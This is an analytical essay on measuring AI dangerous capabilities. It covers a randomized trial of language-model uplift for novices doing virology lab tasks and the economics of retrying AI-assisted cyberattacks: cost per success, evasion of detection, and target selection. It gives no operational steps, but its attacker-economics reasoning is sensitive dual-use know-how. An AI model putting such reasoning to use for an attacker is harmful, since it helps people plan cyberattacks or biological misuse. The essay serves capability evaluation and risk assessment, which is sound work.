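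## When each attempt is a person: a laboratory biology trial

Testers can rerun a model as often as their budget allows, but some dangerous capabilities also involve a person. A model that answers virology questions correctly is more worrying if it lets an untrained person do laboratory work that they could not have done with a search engine. Researchers call this improvement uplift, and measuring it requires two groups of people, one with the model and one without.

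*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on laboratory tasks in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, received no technical instruction and handled only low-risk materials.

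The preregistered primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%).

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With language models (77 people) | Ratio of rates | One-sided p-value |
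|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.29 |

Hong and colleagues calculated the p-values with a one-sided Fisher's exact test of whether the models helped. None of the differences is significant at the 5% level.

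### One person, one observation

Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but their tries were not independent, because people learn from their mistakes and bring the same skills each time. Each person's eight weeks therefore count as one attempt. Participants with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but these prompts don't increase the sample size.

People remember their earlier attempts, so the trial records one success or failure per person and can't measure an individual's success rate. The 6.6% could mean that every novice has a small chance, or that a few able people are very likely to succeed and the rest are almost certain to fail. The comparison is valid either way, because random assignment spreads able people across both groups. But the difference matters for a threat assessment, since the people who try to make a pathogen may not be typical novices.

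The results suggest that ability varied a lot. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains the low completion rate as the product of the success rates on the three tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table gives one expected completion in the internet group and one or two in the other group, but there were five and four, respectively. Part of the reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Even allowing for that, there would be only about two completions per group if success at cloning and virus production were unrelated, so the same people tended to succeed at both.

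### The floor effect

If language models had doubled the success rate, about ten of the 77 people using them would have completed the core tasks, only five more than with the internet alone. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. With five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the success rate, for a statistically significant result.

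This is a floor effect. When hardly anyone succeeds in either group, even a large relative improvement produces only a few extra successes. In cell culture, where more than half of the internet group succeeded, a 25% improvement produced about ten extra successes. The same relative improvement in completing all three core tasks would have produced about one.

For two groups of equal size with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

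n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constants are for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. The formula uses the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% takes about 320 people per group, or 350 with a standard correction for small counts. With the trial's one-sided test, it would still take about 280.

| Success rate without models | People per group to detect a 1.4-fold rise | A doubling | A tripling |
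|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,600 | 2,300 | 770 |
| 6.6% | 1,640 | 320 | 100 |
| 20% | 440 | 80 | 20 |

With the actual groups of 76 and 77, the same approximation gives 28% power to detect a doubling, and the one-sided Fisher test has about 29%. Hong and colleagues calculated 36% power for an odds ratio of 2 (here, a rise to 12.3%) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to 17.4%). They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered.

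The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks, which would have given 90% power with 75 people per group. Their estimate for cell culture was close (53%, compared with an actual 55%), but they expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did.

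Enlarging the trial would be expensive. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). Most of that was fixed, so a trial four times as large would cost less than four times as much, although it would still need laboratory space and staff. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time, which could raise the success rate. If 20% of the internet group completed the tasks, 80 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling to 40%.

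### Intermediate outcomes

Partial progress is more common than full success, so measuring it can reveal smaller effects. If the true success rates in cell culture were the observed 55% and 69%, a trial of this size would detect the difference about half the time. It would detect the same 1.25-fold improvement in completing all three core tasks only about 10% of the time.

In cell culture, people with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average, a significant difference. Their higher success rate also became significant (p = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. But they did not correct for testing four tasks, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Excluding people who attended fewer sessions also weakens randomization's protection against bias, because the models may have affected who stayed.

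The researchers also set a milestone for each task. People with language models reached the milestones for cell culture, cloning and RNA measurement more often than the other group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone, but 14 people with language models met the final criterion. The milestone method requires milestones to be necessary steps, and this one was not, because at least four of those 14 people succeeded without reaching it.

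Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps. The group with language models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all except the last step in cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the steps are not independent. Someone who gets far in a task counts towards every earlier step, so a few extra people who start the task can put one group ahead at most of its steps. A statistical model that used each person's furthest step gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

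Of the 14 people with language models who succeeded at virus production, only four completed all three core tasks, compared with five of nine in the internet group. Cloning was the obstacle, and language models seemed to help least with it. The separate tasks are also hard to compare fairly, because participants chose what to work on and some tasks became available only after others. More people with language models qualified to attempt virus production, which may account for part of their higher success rate on it.

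### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together to make better use of the data. They assumed that each person has some general level of skill and that language models have related effects on different tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

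The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the group with language models mostly did better on the other outcomes, and those results outweigh a difference of one person on this one. That is reasonable if the effects are similar across tasks, but the model can't establish that they are. If language models help with cell culture and hinder cloning, an average across tasks poorly predicts whether anyone completes the whole sequence.

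Pooling also lowered the upper limit on the possible benefit only slightly. The interval for the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62 before pooling and from 0.69 to 2.35 afterwards. A large negative effect became much less plausible, but a doubling remained possible. Because the researchers devised this analysis after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one, it is better suited to suggesting what to test next than to confirming an effect. Five tasks are also very few for estimating how the effect varies between tasks.

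### What the null result rules out

The trial provides good evidence against a very large effect. With four successes among 77 people, the exact 95% interval for the success rate has an upper limit of 12.8%, far below the 40.4% the researchers had planned for. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of language models. The METR post gives an increase of 15 points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. A true increase of that size would have produced a significant result in this trial about 80% of the time.

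Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 language models did not make novices much more likely to finish complex laboratory work, although they see signs of a modest benefit. The data support the first conclusion well when the effect is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio, because they are compatible with the models more than doubling the success rate.

The result also surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people taken before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease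 outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

The METR post agrees that the risk from mid-2025 models was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, but warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do outside them. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for help. The trial also tested only novices, not teams of experts, and gave them a working laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up.

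### Bad advice and newer models

Joe Torres, another senior author, offers a simpler explanation in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found support for this in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They examined a part of the cloning task that requires planning on a computer rather than manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with language models as making the right choice. They found that only 29 were working from a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them completed the task.

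This raises the apparent success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%. If all 60 people who had requested materials had worked from a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the cloning task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that poor advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, held participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect future trials could show more uplift.

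No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found substantial uplift among novices, but on computer-based biology problems that required no laboratory work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of software. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An outcome like speed avoids the floor effect because every participant makes some measurable progress. But the pilot had no group without either model, and its task was unrelated to biology.

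A repeat of the biology trial at the same size might be too small to show whether language models help. The median forecast in a survey by Parry and colleagues was that 7% of people with language models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, the difference in 2026 would be practically undetectable. The difference in 2030 would produce a significant result only about one time in six, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 640 people in each group.

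## What a low success rate costs an attacker who can retry

Each participant in the biology trial had one eight-week attempt. Someone attacking computers with an AI agent can often try again immediately for a few dollars, so a success rate of 1% may offer little protection. In December 2025 Irregular, the security company that tests OpenAI's models, proposed that evaluators also report the expected cost per success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines this as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model solves a challenge in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs $100 on average.

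*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, published in September 2025, had already used this calculation, combining cost per attempt with success rate to price AI-written rules for detecting intrusions. Irregular applied it to attackers and gave results for two of its own challenges. One required the model to exploit an incorrectly used encryption scheme, and the other required it to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

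| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success | Budget for a 50% chance | Budget for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | $156 (41 runs) | $667 (175 runs) |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | $683 (17 runs) | $2,853 (71 runs) |

The last two columns follow from Irregular's figures if attempts are independent. Irregular argues that challenges like these should count as practically solved because many criminals could afford to solve them. For comparison, Anthropic's two Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each.

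### From a success rate to a budget

Let m be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with m attempts still to go on average. So

m = 1 + (1 − p) × m,

which gives m = 1/p. If an attempt costs c on average, the expected cost of a success is c/p.

When p is small, an attacker who can pay for 1/p attempts, the average number needed per success, has only about a 63% chance of succeeding. A 95% chance takes roughly 3/p attempts, the same number a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing a success. A gang that carries out many attacks will pay close to the average cost for each success, but someone who needs one particular success would need to budget for about three times that.

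### One success in 24

Irregular doesn't report how many runs it made, so readers can't tell how precise the two costs are. A success rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. In that case, the exact 95% interval for p would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000. If the rate came from ten successes in 240 runs, the range would be about $530 to $2,000.

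OpenAI's usual method for calculating intervals, the bootstrap, would not solve this problem. It repeatedly resamples the recorded attempts and measures how much the result varies. With one success in 24 attempts, about 36% of those samples would contain no success, making the cost per success infinite. In its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI warns that the method can give overly tight intervals for success rates near zero when attempts are few.

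When every attempt fails, the metric has no finite value, but the total spending still gives a lower bound on the expected cost per success. After n failures costing c each, the rule of three puts the 95% lower bound at about nc/3, a third of the total spending. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. The first result supports a lower bound of about $3,300 if the money paid for many attempts. Opus 4.6's ten failures at The Last Ones cost about $85 each by AISI's estimate, so the exact bound is only about $330.

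Irregular treats zero successes as a likely sign of a real limit on the model's ability. This gives too much weight to the difference between zero successes and one. A model that succeeds in 4.16% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing 24 times in a row. METR (2026) describes a related metric, the minimum spending needed to reach a chosen score. It has the same difficulty because it is finite only if the model can reach that score.

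### The length of each attempt

Expected cost per success also depends on when testers stop an unsuccessful run. In Irregular's network example, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the average across all runs was $40.18, because failed runs often continued to the limit of 1,000 iterations. If one run in 24 succeeded and the attacker stopped every run at $10, that success would cost about $240 instead of $965. But choosing the limit after seeing one early success is risky, because the next success might take much longer.

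AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, recommends calculating the cost per success at several token limits. With a very low limit, almost no attempt succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the limit rises, then increases again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. Both organisations found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

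The token limit per attempt that uses the fewest tokens per success can be well below the one with the highest success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The shorter attempts would use at most 40 million tokens per success on average. The longer ones would use at least 117 million if failed attempts run to the limit. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore prefer the short attempts, while one with a single chance would choose the long one.

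Some tasks can't be solved cheaply in this way. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so even the longer attempts were affordable.

### Targets that never give way

The formula 1/p assumes that attempts are independent. They often aren't when they all have the same target, because whatever stopped the first attempt may stop the others too.

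Suppose an attacker chooses targets at random from a large population in which the model's average success rate is 1%. The model might have a 1% chance of breaking into every target, or it might break into 2% of the targets half the time and never break into the rest.

| Attacker's plan | Chance of a success if every target has p = 1% | Chance if 2% of targets have p = 50% and the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
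| 1 attempt at one target | 1% | 1% |
| 10 attempts at one target | 10% | 2% |
| 100 attempts at one target | 63% | 2% |
| 10 attempts at each of 10 targets | 63% | 18% |
| 1 attempt at each of 100 targets | 63% | 63% |

The two populations give the same result if an attacker tries a hundred targets once each, but different results if the attacker tries one target a hundred times. In the second population, a single failure lowers the probability that the target is breakable from 2% to about 1%, so another attempt at it has only a 0.5% chance of success. A new target still has a 1% chance, so an attacker who can choose targets should switch after a failure. Pooled results would give an expected 100 attempts per success in both populations, even though 98% of targets in the second can't be broken however much the attacker spends.

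Irregular's tests of OpenAI models suggest that real targets vary widely in difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real software and hardware without planted flaws, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. At the budgets tested, a criminal willing to attack any of these products would have had dozens of options, but one who needed a fully hardened target would have had none.

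An attacker may still break the unsolved targets by changing the prompt or tools after a failure, or by keeping progress already made, even where identical attempts would fail.

### When a failure can end the campaign

Retrying also becomes harder if defenders notice. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, for example because the defenders find the intruder and close the way in. Let s be the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails and the campaign survives, the attacker's chance is s again, so

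s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s,

and therefore

s = p / (p + d − pd).

With p = 1% and d = 5%, the campaign succeeds only 17% of the time, even if the attacker has unlimited money.

| Success rate per attempt | Eventual success if d = 1% | If d = 5% | If d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

Reliability matters far more here than it does for an attacker who can retry without risk. At d = 5%, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% increases the chance of eventual success from 17% to 69%. Without detection, the same improvement would only reduce the time and money needed to succeed.

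The expected number of attempts per success does not capture this difference. At p = 1% and d = 5%, a campaign lasts about 17 attempts on average and succeeds 17% of the time. An attacker who moves to a new target after each detection still needs an average of 100 attempts per success, the same as without detection.

The cost does rise if being detected is expensive for the attacker. On average, d(1 − p)/p campaigns are detected per success, or about five in this example. If attempts cost $3.81 each and every detection forced the attacker to spend $1,000 on new servers and accounts, the expected cost would rise from $381 to about $5,300. Most of that would come from being caught, so cheaper AI models would hardly reduce the total.

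### Many targets or one

Irregular proposed the metric mainly with criminals in mind who have limited resources, attack many systems and need only some of the attacks to work. Their failed attacks often leave the target unchanged and have few consequences, while defenders must pick out the real attacks from a large volume of harmless traffic. Such an attacker can realistically try each of a hundred targets once, and a 1% success rate gives little protection if each attempt takes few resources.

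Irregular contrasts this with a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants access to one specific system. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, cause political trouble or permanently close that route. The model may also be unable to break into the chosen target at all. The group's chance of success depends on the few attempts it can make before detection, so a low p is much more reassuring here.

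Avoiding detection is especially important against guarded targets, and Irregular's tests show little recent progress on it. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. GPT-5.5 had scored 54% in evasion. These averages cover a small set of challenges, so they don't provide a value of d for any real network.

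In "EDR Evasion", one scenario in OpenAI's cyber range, the agent must find out the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them. If it sets off too many defences at once, the system temporarily locks it out. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 as passing this scenario, which GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had failed. But a temporary lockout only delays the next attempt, and a model can still pass by succeeding in one of 16 fresh starts, while a real intruder might not get a second.

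The company that runs the model can also detect an attacker. OpenAI monitors the use of Astra and tries to disrupt misuse, so each attempt through its service gives it another chance to notice. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers avoids that risk, though they may succeed less often.

### Attackers' costs and defenders' costs

Irregular acknowledges that a tester's costs may be a poor estimate of an attacker's. A sophisticated group might invest in better tools and then spend less on each attempt, while a beginner who could not reproduce the tester's set-up would spend more. Tests without active defences can also make an attack look too cheap. Irregular recommends adding a safety margin to the cost, but doesn't suggest a size.

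Checking results also takes time, which the token bill leaves out. Most of o3's vulnerability reports were false, and checking them all would have cost far more than running the attempts.

A cheap model can be a better choice for an attacker than a more capable one. AISI estimates that a run at The Last Ones cost about 71 times as much with Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the two models would have the same expected cost per success if DeepSeek succeeded about 1/71 as often. System cards usually focus on a company's strongest model, so they can miss cases where a cheaper model would be more useful to an attacker.

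Defenders can also retry, by running the same model on their own program at the same 1% success rate and fixing whatever flaws it finds. But a defender has to find every flaw that an attacker might use, while the attacker needs only one. If a program has ten flaws and each attempt has a separate 1% chance of finding each of them, an attacker needs about 10 attempts on average to find the first, and a defender needs about 290 to find them all. At $3.81 per attempt, 290 attempts would still cost only about $1,100, which most software companies could easily afford. Attackers may also use different tools and find flaws that the defender's search would never reach, which is a harder problem than the cost.

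Finding a flaw first also helps only if users receive the fix in time. In one test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, developers had added a fix to a program's public source code 55 minutes before the run began. Sol found the change, identified the flaw it repaired and exploited the unpatched version within five hours of the fix. The fixed version came out four days later.

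Other defensive work may benefit less from repeated attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares AI agents for attack and defence, taking cost into account. According to its abstract, success in investigating security alerts depends more on careful use of tools and records than on a larger reasoning budget. A defender may also struggle to tell which of many attempts was right when there is no hidden string or crash to confirm the answer.

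### Are successes getting cheaper?

Irregular warns that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Its tests of OpenAI models suggest that costs have fallen overall, but the decline has been uneven, and most system cards give too little information to measure it in dollars.

| Model | What the system card reports about cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average cost of all trials and of successful trials on one cyber test |
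| GPT-5.2 | $10.80, $3.70 and $12.90 per success in three types of challenge |
| GPT-5.4 | No cost per success |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 times lower cost per success than GPT-5.4 on long attack scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No cost per success |
| GPT-6 Astra | About one-third of Sol's cost per success at equal token prices |

The entry for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Irregular's description of the card. Of the OpenAI cards in the table, only GPT-5.2's includes dollar amounts. OpenAI calculated them at GPT-5's token prices and averaged them over only the challenges the model solved.

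Leaving unsolved challenges out of the average cost can make a better model look more expensive. Suppose a model solves four challenges at $10 per success. Its successor solves the same four at $5 per success and a fifth, previously unsolved, at $500. The average rises from $10 to $104, although the new model is cheaper on every challenge both solve. A fair comparison would use the same challenges for both models and list new solutions separately.

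The largest improvement with a fairly clear cause came with GPT-5.5. Its average success rate on the long attack scenarios was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 in the same card (GPT-5.4's own card gives 11%). The success rate nearly tripled, and the cost per success fell by about the same factor, even though GPT-5.5 has a higher token price ($5 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page).

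Irregular found no further saving with the next model, Sol, whose average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Sol solved one long scenario that GPT-5.5 had not, which may account for part of the difference.

OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that a success with Astra would cost about one-third as much as with Sol if both models' tokens cost the same. But OpenAI lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times Sol's promotional prices of $4 and $20. At these prices, a success with Astra costs about 83% as much as with Sol. Because "one-third" is a rough estimate, the real saving could be close to zero.

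Results from ordinary programming are similar. Willison quotes the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which found that Astra scored two points higher than Sol on coding tasks at maximum effort, for about the same cost. Astra also matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. Buyers got more for their money, but the price of a completed task did not fall by two-thirds.

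Prices can also change without any change in the model. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists an 80% price cut in July 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family. An attack that cost $500 in Luna tokens would have cost $100 after the cut, with the same success rate and number of attempts. Sol's price fell in August by 20% for input and 33% for output. At Sol's earlier price, Astra's saving over Sol would have been about 33% to 44% instead of 17%.

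Irregular suggests publishing token counts next to dollar costs, which would let readers update old results when prices change. None of the OpenAI cards in the table gives token counts for Irregular's tests.
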